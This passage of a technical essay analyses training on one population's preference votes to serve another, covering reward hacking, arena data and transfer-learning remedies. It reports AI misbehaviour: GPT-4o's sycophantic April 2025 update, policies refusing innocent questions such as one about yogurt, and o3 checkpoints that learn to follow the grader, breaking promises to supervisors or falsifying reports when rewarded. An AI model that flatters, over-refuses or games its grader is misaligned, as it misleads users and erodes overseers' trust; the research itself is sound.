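Zhang and colleagues tried to steer models towards each of the four values with four methods, including direct preference optimisation. All four methods worked poorly with ordinary sampled responses, even those in PRISM, which came from 21 models, but improved substantially with the more varied sets. The experiment measured how well responses expressed a given value, so it doesn't show how much more the people who hold that value would like the resulting policy.

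This finding makes negative transfer harder to detect. Suppose a developer trains one policy on secular raters' judgments of ordinary responses and another on traditional raters' judgments of the same kind of responses. The two policies may be nearly alike, and even traditional raters may see no difference between them. The developer could conclude that the source data are harmless, when the target-only baseline is actually weak because the responses gave the target population no chance to express its preference. Collecting more target votes on the same kinds of responses would help very little.

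### Training on arena data

LMArena's public voters are among the most attractive sources of preference data, and some developers have access to far more of that data than others. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) tests how much that access helps. It fine-tuned the same seven-billion-parameter base model three times, drawing 0%, 30% or 70% of the training examples from LMArena battles and the rest from a private collection covering instruction following, other languages, mathematics and code.

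They then tested the models on MMLU and on Arena-Hard, a set of 500 difficult prompts from the site. GPT-4o judged each Arena-Hard response against one from Llama 3.1 8B.

| Share of arena data | Win rate on Arena-Hard | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

Training on arena data more than doubled the win rate on Arena-Hard, a test built to resemble the arena, without any tuning of the training settings. However, GPT-4o judged the responses in place of human voters. Arena-Hard's ranking of models has a 98.6% correlation with the ranking from human votes, but a correlation across existing models may not hold for a policy trained on arena data, just as a correlation under the reference policy may not hold after optimisation.

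The gain could come from learning the voters' tastes or from practice on the kinds of question they ask. *The Leaderboard Illusion* reports that 7.3% of the prompts from December 2024 reappeared exactly in January 2025, or 9% counting near-duplicates. If Arena-Hard overlapped with the training data to a similar degree, repeated prompts could account for at most about 9 of the 26 points gained. Familiarity with the site's usual subjects may explain more. A sample of 33,000 conversations contained dozens of questions about Star Trek and none about Chaucer, and the site's users are disproportionately software developers.

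The paper treats the MMLU results as a sign that the gains don't generalise. MMLU didn't improve, but the evidence of harm is weak, since the score fell by 2.1 points at 30% arena data and by only 0.6 at 70%. All three runs had the same number of training steps, so the arena examples also displaced examples of mathematics and other skills. The experiment therefore compares different data mixtures and can't show what would happen if a developer added arena data and kept everything else.

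An exam score also doesn't measure another population's preferences. A policy could keep all its knowledge and still become worse for clinicians, for example by adopting a tone that arena voters enjoy. Asking clinicians to compare the 0% and 70% models would test this directly.

The mix of voters on the arena changes over time. Prompts in languages other than English rose from 23.9% of the total in April 2023 to 43.5% in January 2025, and Russian alone rose from 1% to 15.7% by December 2024. A policy trained on the site's early votes and evaluated on its later ones would therefore be trained on one population's preferences and evaluated on another's.

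### Changing the objective through the prompt

A developer might avoid choosing one population's preferences by training a policy to follow whatever preferences the prompt states. Lee, Cho and Park (2026), in *Which Preferences to Train On?*, train a single policy this way. Each prompt begins with weights, such as "Be 80% harmless, 20% helpful", and the policy's reward is the average of two reward models' scores, weighted accordingly. During training, the method puts more emphasis on the weightings on which the policy performs worst at that point.

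The harmlessness and helpfulness objectives conflict strongly. Given two responses from the model before this training, their reward models preferred the same one only 26% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Optimising either objective alone would probably lower the other from the first step.

Lee and colleagues tested transfer by taking a policy trained on harmlessness and helpfulness and asking it for mixtures of humour and helpfulness, changing only the text before the prompt. They also ran the test in the other direction. The transferred policy covered most of the range of trade-offs between the new objectives. Before this training, the same instructions barely changed the model's responses, and its range was four to five times narrower.

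Lee and colleagues conclude that the policy learned to follow a stated preference. A simpler possibility is that it learned only to write more when the helpfulness weight was high, which could be enough to cover much of the new range. Helpfulness was part of both pairs, and thorough answers score higher on its reward, while brief, casual answers score higher on the humour reward. Refusals, which often score well on the harmlessness reward, are also short. A test with two new objectives, both unrelated to length, would help to distinguish these explanations.

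In both cases, only responsiveness to an instruction transferred. That would help a developer only if they could describe in words how clinicians' preferences differ from the public's. Developers usually collect clinicians' votes because the difference shows up only in the clinicians' choices.

A second test in the same paper comes closer to having another population judge the policy. Lee and colleagues rescored existing responses with reward models that were not used in training. Their method still outperformed the others, but the new scores revealed a problem with every method on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data. When the prompt put most weight on harmlessness, the policies refused innocent questions, including one about the health benefits of yogurt. The reward model used in training scored these refusals highly, but the new one penalised them. The problem did not arise on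 a dataset of harmful prompts, where refusing was appropriate.

### Do demographic labels identify populations?

Training on "conservative" or "female" ratings makes sense only if these labels identify people with distinct preferences. Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025) give reasons to doubt that they do in *Beyond Demographics*. They combined five datasets containing 147,297 ratings from 2,614 annotators in the United States, who had rated texts for intimacy, offensiveness, politeness, safety or sentiment. They then fine-tuned an eight-billion-parameter Llama model, built like a reward model, to predict each person's ratings. Some versions received only the text, while others also received either the annotator's age, gender, race and education or an identification number.

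For annotators who appeared in the training data, demographic labels improved predictions a little, and annotator identification numbers improved them much more. Using both was no better than using the identification numbers alone. For new annotators, adding demographic labels to the text barely improved predictions.

Orlikowski and colleagues traced the small benefit of the demographic labels to people whose combination of age, gender, race and education was unique in the data, so the labels identified them individually. For people with common profiles, the labels brought no consistent improvement. The model had apparently memorised individuals and learned very little about groups.

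Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, reach a more favourable view of the labels, based partly on DICES, the dataset that supplied the safety ratings in *Beyond Demographics*. In DICES, 123 people each judged the same 350 conversations. For each demographic group, the researchers took the majority verdict on every conversation and fitted a short set of rules that predicted when the group would call a response unsafe.

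The rules differed between groups. In one conversation, the model suggested tea for a cough, which a reader could take as medical advice. College-educated raters labelled the response unsafe, while raters with a high-school education or less labelled it safe. Most groups' rules also identified some conversations that the group considered unsafe but the overall majority considered safe. A policy trained on overall majority verdicts would not learn these objections.

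Some of these differences may not reflect values. Oesterling and colleagues found that some annotators had judged the whole conversation, although the instructions asked only about the model's response. If one group made this mistake more often, it would seem to have stricter standards. Some differences may also be due to chance, since two groups' majority verdicts can easily differ on conversations that divide everyone almost evenly. Repeating the analysis with random groups of the same sizes would show how many distinctive rules arise by chance. Oesterling and colleagues make no causal claim about identity and warn against using their results to predict individuals.

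The two findings are compatible. Suppose 55% of one group and 45% of another call a response unsafe. With large enough samples, the two groups' majorities will disagree, but knowing a person's group raises the accuracy of predicting that person's rating only from 50% to 55%.

A difference of this size, 0.4 in log-odds, can still matter for training. It is enough for naive pooling with a large source to do harm once there are more than about 25 target votes. Pooling can therefore bias the reward even when the group label is almost no help in predicting an individual's preferences.

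The weakness of the labels matters more when judging whom the resulting policy serves. A policy fitted to the average conservative may suit many conservatives badly, and national labels probably have the same problem, because Zhang and colleagues found variation within every country. Identifying individual raters, which methods that learn personal weights require, captures more of this variation. Profession may be a more informative label than age or gender, because clinicians share training that bears directly on medical answers, but neither study examined professions.

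### The missing experiment

None of these studies had members of a target population compare policies trained on their own population's preferences, on another population's and on both. An experiment that did so would start every policy from the same reference model and use the same procedure to choose β. It would train one policy on the other population's votes alone. Then, at each of several target sample sizes, perhaps 50, 200, 800 and 3,200 votes, it would train one policy on the target votes alone and another on both populations' votes. Members of the target population whose votes were not used in training would compare the responses without knowing which policy produced them.

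The judges would compare the source-only policy with the reference policy, and each combined policy with the target-only policy trained on the same number of target votes. The results would show at what target sample size, if any, the source data starts to do harm. To learn how much difference chance alone creates, the researchers could repeat the experiment with a random subset of the source population as the target.

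The judging would take a lot of work but would be feasible. If the target population preferred one policy to another 55% of the time, researchers would need about 780 independent judgments for an 80% chance of detecting the preference. The five comparisons described here would take about 3,900 judgments, roughly two and a half times as many as MedArena collected from clinicians in eight months. Detecting a 53% preference would take nearly three times as many.

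Starting with countries would cost less than starting with professions. Zhang and colleagues' dataset, Community Alignment, covers the same five countries and uses the more varied sets of responses. At least ten people judged each of 2,582 of these sets, which would help researchers estimate, before training anything, how far two countries' preferences differ. Researchers could use one country as the target and the other four as the source, and would then have to pay only for the final judging.

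## Reward hacking that comes from whose preferences were used

Suppose a developer ran that experiment and clinicians preferred the reference policy to the one trained on the public's votes. The developer may have estimated the public's reward badly, in which case the public might dislike the policy too. Or the estimate may be accurate, and the public wants something that clinicians don't. Collecting more public votes would help only in the first case.

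### Estimation error and the gap between populations

Let π̂ be the policy that the developer gets from a limited number of source votes. By the identity derived earlier, its shortfall on the target objective is β·KL(π̂ ‖ π_T). Inserting the source's best policy π_S splits this into two parts:

target shortfall = β·KL(π̂ ‖ π_S) + E[β·log(π_S / π_T)],

where the average is over π̂'s own responses. The first part is the policy's shortfall on the source's objective. It comes from errors in the estimated reward, and it goes to zero with enough source votes, a flexible enough reward model and complete training. The second part then settles at β·KL(π_S ‖ π_T), which is the cost of having learned the wrong population's preferences perfectly.

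The two parts can offset each other. In the earlier example, 90% of the source population and 60% of the target population prefer response A, with β = 1 and an even reference policy. If sampling noise lowers the estimate of the source's preference to 80%, the trained policy produces A 80% of the time. Its target shortfall is 0.09, about half from each part. Unlimited source votes would remove the first part but raise the second to 0.23, leaving the target population worse off. If noise had instead raised the estimate to 95%, the shortfall would have been 0.33, and unlimited votes would have reduced it to 0.23.

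Averaged over many datasets, unbiased estimation noise doesn't offset the gap, so its squared error adds to the gap's. For a linear reward with d features, the earlier formulas give a squared error in the reward differences of about 4d/n_S from estimation plus Δ² from the gap. The table uses d = 1,600 and Δ = 0.4.

| Source votes | Estimation error | Gap between populations | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
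| 10,000 | 0.64 | 0.16 | 0.80 |
| 40,000 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.32 |
| 136,000 | 0.05 | 0.16 | 0.21 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.01 | 0.16 | 0.17 |

With as many votes as LMArena's release contains, about three quarters of the error would already come from the gap.

Training on unlimited source data leads to the source's optimum because the procedure contains no information about anyone else's preferences. *Alignment by Socialization* (2026) makes a similar point about AI agents that developers keep or drop according to their rewards. It describes selection entirely by how often each action earns a reward in each situation. This frequency doesn't record who evaluated the action or by what criteria, so the surviving agents reflect the judgments of whoever did the evaluating.

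### What the usual remedies can reduce

Most standard remedies for reward hacking address only the estimation error.

| Remedy | Estimation error | Gap between populations |
|---|---|---|
| More source votes | Reduces it | No effect |
| Larger reward model | Reduces it if the old model was too simple | Can make more of it visible to the policy |
| Ensemble trained on the source votes | Detects some of it | No effect |
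| Pessimism about rarely compared responses | Limits the damage | Little effect on common responses |
| Staying near the reference policy | Sometimes limits the damage | Limits the damage, along with any benefit |

A larger reward model can do harm because it learns the source preferences in more detail, including those that don't match the target preferences. For example, if it learns the public's dislike of being sent for tests, the policy will recommend fewer tests.

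Singha (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, reduces the weight of a reward when annotators disagree about it or when the models in an ensemble, trained separately on the same task, give different estimates of an action's value. Where the models' estimates differ, the data probably contain little information about the right answer. In simulated tasks, this method cut reward-hacking incidents by up to 93.6%, and it still prevented nearly all safety violations when Singha added 10% to 30% random noise to the annotations.

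The method assumes that the average error in the reward is at most some increasing function of the two kinds of disagreement. This assumption fails when people in the source population agree with each other but not with the target. Suppose every member of the public gives a response 3 points and every clinician gives it −1. With enough public votes, both kinds of disagreement vanish, but the error is still 4. For the assumption to hold, the function would have to be at least 4 at every level of disagreement, so low disagreement would no longer indicate a trustworthy reward.

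An ensemble of reward models could detect part of the gap if each model were trained on a different group's preferences. Separate models for nurses, medical students and the public would give different scores to some responses on which the groups differ. The ensemble would still miss any response that all three groups like and doctors don't.

Pessimistic methods favor policies that do well even if the uncertain parts of the reward turn out to be low. This uncertainty usually comes from having few source votes on a response, so it shrinks as votes accumulate, even if the target population disagrees with those votes. The correlated-proxy methods described earlier allow for lasting disagreement between the source and target populations, but they need target labels to estimate its size.

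### Two ways that chance misleads the policy

Rashidinejad and Tian (2024), in *Sail into the Headwind*, study estimation error by itself. They assume that every vote follows the Bradley–Terry model with the true reward, so when there are two populations, their "true reward" is the source population's reward. They distinguish two failures, both of which happen when the dataset has very few comparisons involving some response.

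In Type I reward hacking, a poor response wins a comparison by luck. Suppose good response A appears in most comparisons and poor response C in only one, against A. If C's true reward is one point lower, C still wins 27% of the time. When it does, the data contains no other comparison involving C to offset the result, so direct preference optimisation can keep lowering its loss by making C more probable relative to A.

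Type II reward hacking happens when a good response loses a preference comparison by chance. The reference policy may already write that response often, but the dataset comes from other models that rarely produced it. If the response appears in only one comparison and loses, training makes the model write it less often, and the model ends up worse than before.

Rashidinejad and Tian prove that both failures can occur with only three responses, whose rewards lie between 0 and 1. In their Type I examples, the trained policy's average reward is more than 0.15 below the best achievable with a probability of at least 1/(e(1 + e)), or about 10%. In their Type II examples, the gap is more than 0.1 with the same minimum probability. The 10% seems to be the product of a 37% chance that a rare response appears exactly once and a 27% chance that the wrong response then wins the comparison.

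These results hold for datasets of any size above two or three comparisons. A response with a fixed share of the comparisons would eventually collect enough votes to make its estimation error small, so the results must concern responses so rare that they appear about once even in a large dataset. A language model can write an enormous number of different responses, so some will always be this rare.

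Staying near the reference policy prevents neither failure in these examples, even with the χ² penalty at low β. This is compatible with that penalty's guarantee in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, which assumes that the developer sampled the compared responses from the reference policy. Public votes on other models' responses don't meet this condition, so a developer who reuses them faces extra estimation error as well as the difference between populations.

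Rashidinejad and Tian's method combines a pessimistic reward with labels that change during training, so that unreliable comparisons gradually stop affecting the model. It beat direct preference optimisation by up to 13.0 points on AlpacaEval 2.0 and 11.5 on Arena-Hard. Its guarantee is that the policy performs about as well as the best policy that the data cover well, but performance is still measured by the source's reward.

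The gap between populations can produce both patterns even without chance errors in the votes. The public may like a response that clinicians consider poor, or dislike a test that clinicians consider necessary. New votes can distinguish this gap from such errors. In the earlier four-response example, the public prefers D to A by one point, while clinicians prefer A to D by three. If the developer collected 100 new votes from each group on this pair, D would win about 73 of the public's votes and 5 of the clinicians'. If D's high score had come from a lucky vote, D would have won fewer of the public's new votes.

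### Almost every pair of rewards is hackable

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call two rewards hackable if switching from one policy to another can raise one reward and lower the other. The definition is symmetric, so it doesn't matter which reward is the true one.

Skalse and colleagues prove that, over the set of all policies, two rewards are unhackable only if they rank all policies in the same order or one of them gives every policy the same score. Two rewards that rank responses in the same order can still rank policies differently, because a policy's score is the average reward of its responses, weighted by how often it produces each one.

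The earlier example with three responses shows this. Both groups rank them A, B, C, but clinicians see a large difference between A and B, and the public sees a large difference between B and C.

| Policy | Clinicians' average reward | Public's average reward |
|---|---|---|
| A half the time, C half the time | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| Always B | 0.4 | 2.2 |

Switching from the mixed policy to B raises the public's reward by 0.9 and lowers the clinicians' by 0.9.

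For a chatbot, the two rewards rank all policies the same way only if one equals the other times a positive constant that is the same for every prompt, plus a constant that can vary by prompt. Suppose the public and clinicians want the same answers, but the public cares twice as much about diet questions as clinicians do. A policy that improves its diet answers at the expense of its drug answers might then please the public and disappoint clinicians. Any two populations that differ are therefore hackable, unless the only difference is that one votes more carefully than the other, by the same factor on every pair.

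This makes the definition a poor guide to choosing a source. The strict examiner from the earlier approval example counts as hackable with respect to the clinicians, yet the examiner's approvals improved the policy more than the clinicians' own did. Skalse and colleagues call their definition conservative and suggest that later work should look for hackable proxies that are safe under limited optimisation.

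The correlation between the rewards roughly indicates the risk. If the reference policy writes four responses equally often and the correlation is 0.70, about a quarter of the small random changes to the policy that raise the source reward lower the target reward. At 0.95, about a tenth do. But training starts by moving the policy in the direction that the source reward indicates, not in a random one, and this helps the target whenever the covariance between the rewards is positive.

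The result also changes if the developer has only a few policies to choose from. Skalse and colleagues prove that every finite set of policies allows some unhackable pairs that are neither equivalent nor constant. In one of their examples, a robot chooses which of three rooms to clean, and the true reward is 1 for each room cleaned. A proxy that leaves out the kitchen is unhackable, because it never ranks a worse set of rooms above a better one. A proxy that counts only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms. Similarly, clinicians and the public might disagree about many responses but agree on the order of three finished models, in which case it would be safe to choose among those models by public vote.

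### Is it hacking to serve the wrong group well?

Laidlaw and colleagues' definition requires that a positively correlated proxy produce a policy worse than the reference policy. The two definitions classify several of the earlier cases differently.

| Case | Hackable pair | Reward hacking as Laidlaw and colleagues define it |
|---|---|---|
| Same ranking of responses, different margins | Yes | No, the target reward rises |
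| Four-response example at β = 2 | Yes | No, the target reward is still above its starting point |
| Four-response example at β = 0.5 | Yes | Yes |
| The public wants the opposite of what clinicians want | Yes | No, the rewards never correlated positively |

The last row is the clearest case of a policy that serves the wrong group, but Laidlaw and colleagues' definition of reward hacking excludes it because the public's reward was never a plausible proxy. Singha instead defines reward hacking as a proxy greatly overestimating the true reward for some action. Applying that definition to preference data requires a convention for choosing the constant in each prompt's rewards, because adding a constant to every reward for a prompt doesn't change the comparisons.

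One can reasonably argue that a policy that faithfully serves the wrong group isn't reward hacking. In the usual examples, the people who set the reward would object if they saw what the policy was doing. Skalse and colleagues mention a robot from 2017 that fooled the reward model by moving between the camera and the object it was supposed to grasp. Later work on language models raised the worry that people reward answers that only look correct. In both cases, the raters would change their verdict if they had a better view. By contrast, the public might see everything about the policy trained on its votes and still approve.

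The opposing argument is that the developer wanted to serve clinicians and used the public's reward as a stand-in. Optimisation raised the public's reward while the clinicians' reward fell. If the policy ends up below the reference policy on the clinicians' reward, this fits the ordinary meaning of reward hacking, and the sincerity of the public's preferences doesn't make the product any better for a hospital.

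The second view seems right for deciding whether to release a policy, because it depends only on the result for the people who matter. But the term "reward hacking" can mislead a developer deciding what to fix, because it suggests a flaw in the reward model that more data or a better penalty would remove. If new votes from the source population still favour the policy, the developer has to change whose preferences the training uses.

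### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update that made GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, noticeably more sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI had concluded that the model was not behaving as intended. It changed the system prompt that night and on Monday began returning to the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

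The update combined several changes, including better use of memory, fresher data and a new reward signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. According to OpenAI's early assessment, each change had looked beneficial alone, but together they may have made the model more sycophantic. The company believes the changes weakened the influence of its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user feedback probably increased the sycophancy because it sometimes favours agreeable responses.

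The exponential in the policy formula shows how changes that each look harmless could do this. In a hypothetical example, a flattering reply earns one point less total reward than a plain one, and each of three changes adds half a point to it. With β = 0.1 and a reference policy that writes both replies equally often, the trained policy flatters 0.005% of the time before the changes. Any single change raises this to 0.7%, which a test could easily miss, and all three together raise it to 99.3%. OpenAI published no experiment that separates the effects of the changes.

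Before the release, OpenAI gave the model to a small number of users and looked at their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, their choices between responses and their usage. These results were good, as were the automated evaluations of behaviour. But users' ratings were also part of the training signal, so the test measured much the same reactions from much the same people as training had. It could show that OpenAI had estimated users' immediate reactions badly, but not that these reactions differed from what the company wanted.

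Some of OpenAI's expert testers had noticed that the model "felt" slightly off. They had not been looking specifically for sycophancy, and OpenAI's release tests did not measure it. OpenAI weighed the testers' impressions against positive results from users and released the model, a decision it later called wrong. The judgments of a few people who knew the intended behaviour were more informative than those of many users. OpenAI has since said that it will include sycophancy in its release tests and let behaviour problems block a release even when user tests look good.

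By the test of fresh votes, this was mainly a gap in preferences. New users approved of the model, so the training had apparently captured their immediate reactions well. However, the two populations are harder to separate than clinicians and the public, because the source and target preferences can belong to the same person at different times. OpenAI was monitoring user feedback during the weekend when it changed its mind, so some users may have liked individual replies but disliked the model after longer use.

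OpenAI's earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, adds that one default personality can't suit every preference of 500 million weekly users. This is true but not a full explanation, because encouraging impulsive actions would be a problem even if the user asked for it.

### When a policy learns to follow the grader

So far, the policy has produced whatever earns a high estimated reward. A capable model could instead learn to work out what its grader, meaning whatever process scores its outputs, will reward. During training, this can look exactly like doing what the developer intended.

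Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, call this reward-seeking and measure it by changing what a model believes about its grader. They fine-tune one copy of the model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and internal memos. These state, for example, that the grader prefers one style of code and that users prefer another. A second copy gets the same kind of documents with the preferences swapped. The grader gap is

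(rate of the style when the grader prefers it and users don't) − (rate when users prefer it and the grader doesn't).

Swapping the preferences matters because a model that learned only about the grader might infer that users want the same thing. In early tests with a single authority, models did make such inferences, and the method couldn't identify whom they had been trained to please.

Højmark and colleagues applied the method to four stages of a training run for OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model, before any safety training. They compared the grader with users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional EU law, using three neutral choices of coding style and 36 fine-tuned models per stage. Averaged over 14 coding evaluations, the tendency to follow the grader rather than each of the other three authorities was stronger at later stages. When the documents set two of those three against each other,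 the gap between them changed comparatively little across stages.

Another experiment replaced coding style with honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but could then complete its task only by using that tool. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

| Stage of training | Grader rewards completing the task, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants the task completed |
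|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The late model was less honest than the early one when the documents said that dishonesty was rewarded, and more honest when they said that honesty was rewarded. Its behaviour had become easier to steer, but only by changing its beliefs about the grader. The pattern appeared again in a second test, in which the model could falsify regulatory reports.

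The trend was clear on short programming problems and the promise task, but mixed on two of the other evaluations that Højmark and colleagues examined closely. They considered several alternative explanations, including that later models might just absorb the documents better, and concluded that none accounted for the results. To check the method, they tested an open model that Redwood Research, a safety organisation, had trained to cheat on coding tests. On one style choice, its average grader gap was 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original model. The gap for a weaker cheating model rose from 2 to 15. According to *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a summary by the same team, these results match Redwood's own view of how strongly each model had learned to cheat.

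In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) independently tried to repeat the result on Olmo 3 and did not find the effect. Olmo 3 is an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning on tasks that a program can check. Its training may have been too short or too different to produce the effect, so the o3 result is best treated as evidence about one training run.

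Reward-seeking would make both parts of the earlier decomposition less informative, because they describe the policy only on prompts like those in training. Suppose a developer has closed the gap by training on clinicians' votes. A policy that has learned what clinicians want would score as well as one that has learned to produce whatever its grader rewards. The two would behave differently later, when the model predicts that someone else is grading or that nobody is. Højmark and colleagues argue that more varied training data might not fix this, since a reward-seeker that correctly predicts what its graders will reward never loses reward.

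### Does mixing many populations encourage reward-seeking?

Varied training may even make reward-seeking more likely. *Physics of RL* uses a simple mathematical model to argue that every training environment reinforces a habit of thinking about reward, whereas a skill specific to one environment is reinforced only there. Enough extra variety can make the habit dominate even if it starts out rarer. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) develops a more general framework for the pressures that make a trait more common during training. Most arguments about these pressures are still qualitative, and the framework is meant to give researchers measurements for testing them.

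Pooling votes from many populations doesn't create this kind of variety if the developer fits one reward model to all the votes. The policy then faces a single grader with averaged tastes, however many populations voted. The number of populations matters when the policy can tell which one is judging. With ten populations and a fixed number of updates, the policy practices satisfying each population's particular tastes in a tenth of the updates, but it practices working out who is judging in all of them. That habit earns reward only if the policy can tell the populations apart.

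The policy can guess which population is judging if each has its own reward model and its own kind of prompt. Even then, the benefit may be small. Suppose two equally common populations have opposite majorities on 10% of pairs, and each splits 70–30 on those pairs. There, a policy that ignores the judge matches the rater's preference 50% of the time on average, and one that identifies the judge matches it 70% of the time. The gain over all pairs is two percentage points. In a coding task, by contrast, knowing what a hidden test checks can determine the whole reward. According to a reader's comment on *Physics of RL*, reward-seeking must also transfer between environments more easily than the model can learn each environment's own skills. That condition may not hold here, because it is probably easy to learn that clinicians like tests and the public likes reassurance.

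The argument about varied training therefore gives little reason to avoid mixing populations, except where they disagree often and the prompt reveals which population is judging. Even then, some adaptation is desirable, because a clinician who asks a question should get an answer suited to clinicians. It is a problem only if the policy adapts to the person scoring the answer instead of the person asking. On MedArena, clinicians judge answers to their own questions, so the data can't distinguish adapting to the asker from adapting to the scorer. Having clinicians also judge answers to the public's questions would make it possible to distinguish them.

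The contrastive method could test this. Researchers would train one policy on a single population's votes and another on several populations' votes, with the same total number of updates. They would then fine-tune copies of each on documents stating that users want brief answers and the grader rewards long ones, or the reverse. If mixing populations encourages reward-seeking, the second policy should show a larger grader gap.

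## Choosing and correcting a source with a small target sample

Suppose a developer trains one policy with the public's votes and one without, and asks clinicians to choose between their responses. If clinicians prefer the policy trained without the public's votes 52% of the time, the public's votes did some harm. To have an 80% chance of telling this from an even split, in a conventional test at the 5% level, the developer needs

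n = (1.96 · 0.5 + 0.84 · √(0.52 · 0.48))² / 0.02² ≈ 4,900

independent comparisons, compared with about 780 for the 55% preference considered earlier. The table shows the chance of detecting each preference with different numbers of comparisons.

| Comparisons | True preference 52% | True preference 55% |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 7% | 17% |
| 400 | 13% | 52% |
| 1,571 | 35% | 98% |
| 4,900 | 80% | Nearly 100% |

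Even a test as large as MedArena's whole dataset would probably miss the smaller effect. A 52% preference can result from serious failures on a small share of prompts. Suppose the two policies were equally good on 96% of prompts, and the one trained on the public's votes always lost on the other 4%, which in a hospital might be the questions about chest pain. Clinicians would then also prefer the other policy 52% of the time.

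### Votes on the pairs where two models disagree

Comparing two reward models takes fewer votes than comparing two policies. If both models pick the same winner for a pair, a vote on that pair doesn't show which model is more accurate. Suppose they disagree on 10% of pairs, and one of them predicts clinicians' choices 2 points more accurately overall. On the disputed pairs, clinicians side with the better model 60% of the time, and about 190 votes on such pairs are enough to detect this. A random sample would need about 1,900 pairs to include that many disputed ones. The developer can find these by running both models on unlabelled pairs.

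The procedure of Hanneke and Kpotufe uses the same fact, and it works without knowing the transfer exponent. It fits a predictor to the target votes alone, then keeps every other predictor whose error on those votes is higher by at most

c · √(D · A) + c · A.

D is the share of target pairs on which the two predictors disagree, c is a constant, and A is roughly (d/n_T) · log(n_T/d), plus a small term for the allowed chance of failure. The procedure then picks the remaining predictor with the lowest error on the source votes. A predictor that rarely disagrees with the target-only one has a small D and so must meet a stricter limit, which is how the procedure avoids the larger error of a simple comparison on held-out votes.

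If the source is misleading, the predictor that fits it best fails the target test, and the procedure returns something close to the target-only result. An informative source can help the procedure choose well among predictors that the few target votes couldn't separate.

Hanneke and Kpotufe also give the reverse procedure, which keeps the predictors that do nearly as well as possible on the source and picks the one with the lowest target error. This lets the developer process the source votes in advance and then discard them. But it is safe only if the source's best predictor is also best for the target. If the public and clinicians have opposite majorities on 10% of pairs, a large enough public dataset could rule out every predictor that follows the clinicians on those pairs, and collecting more clinician votes would not restore them.

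If a source may be misleading, the developer can also use a simple accept-or-reject rule. The developer fits a predictor to the source votes alone, uses it if it passes the target test above, and otherwise uses the target-only predictor. Up to constants, the resulting error is no worse than the smaller of the target-only rate and the source's own rate plus the error added by the difference between the populations.

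These guarantees are weak for samples of realistic size. With 1,571 target votes, ten features, c = 1 and a 5% chance of failure, a predictor that disagrees with the target-only one on 10% of pairs passes the test as long as its error is no more than 9 percentage points higher. The most it could be is 10 points higher, so nearly any such source would pass. Hanneke and Kpotufe describe their procedures as theoretical.

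Another of their procedures decides which votes to buy. It spends equal amounts on source and target votes and doubles the spending each round. It stops when the target votes alone guarantee the desired accuracy, or when all the predictors not yet ruled out by the source votes nearly agree on unlabelled target pairs. The total cost is close to that of buying only the better-value kind of vote, even though the developer doesn't know in advance which kind that is. This procedure also requires the two populations to share a best predictor.

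### Adjusting the mix during training

Searching through every predictor in a class is impractical for most models. *Mixed-Sample SGD* (Deng and Kpotufe, 2025) reaches a similar guarantee with stochastic gradient descent, the usual way of training a model in small steps on random examples. At each step, the method draws a target example with probability λ/(1 + λ) and a source example otherwise. It starts at λ = 0, so at first it draws only source examples.

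A second model trains in parallel on the target examples alone. When the main model's loss on a target example exceeds the second model's by more than a set tolerance, λ rises and target examples become more frequent. Otherwise, λ falls. At the end, the method averages the main model's weights over all steps and, if necessary, moves the average to the nearest point where the target loss is close enough to the second model's.

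For linear regression, Deng and Kpotufe prove that, with high probability and enough steps,

target excess error ≤ 26 · min{ε_T, s · ε_S + gap}.

Here ε_T and ε_S are proportional to the number of features divided by the number of target and source examples, respectively. The factor s accounts for covariate shift and equals 1 if the features vary in the same way in both populations. The gap is the excess error, on the target, of the best model for the source.

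Because of the factor of 26, the theorem doesn't rule out negative transfer in the strict sense, but it does limit the harm, however different the source is. Naive pooling has no such limit. In the earlier example with δ = 0.4 and 1,000 target votes, its squared error was 33 times the target-only squared error.

In simulations with 50 features and 100 target examples, Deng and Kpotufe made the source steadily less like the target. The source-only model became much worse, while the mixed model stayed about as good as the better of the source-only and target-only models. They also predicted exam scores at 39 schools from 100 target examples and data on 100 other schools, and the mixed model beat both the source-only and target-only models.

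The usual alternative is to choose the source's influence by cross-validation, which repeatedly holds out part of the target data for testing. It worked about as well in the simulations with 100 target examples, but did badly in two experiments with 50. This is consistent with the detection calculation, since a few held-out examples are not enough to distinguish a slightly helpful source from a slightly harmful one.

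The paper extends the theory to other losses that are strongly convex, meaning they curve upwards in every direction. The loss for a Bradley–Terry reward that is linear in known features is strongly convex if the developer adds a small penalty on large weights. The guarantee would cover only the final layer of a reward model, because the loss is not strongly convex when all the weights of a language model are trained.

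### Using source rewards to decide what people compare

Huang and colleagues assume the developer has several source reward models of unknown quality and can keep collecting target votes during training. The source rewards help choose which responses people see, but the target population supplies every vote. A bad source can therefore waste votes but can't put wrong labels into the data.

The best responses to show are those the target's best policy, π_T, would generate, because votes on them give the most information about that policy. Another policy π covers these responses well when its coverage coefficient, the average of π_T(y | x)/π(y | x) over π_T's responses, is low. The coefficient is 1 if the policies are identical. If π_T generates a response half the time and π generates it a hundredth as often, the coefficient is about 50.

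The developer doesn't know π_T, but Huang and colleagues prove that a policy with a high value must also cover it well. If rewards lie between 0 and R, and no policy's log-probabilities differ from the reference policy's by more than R/β, then

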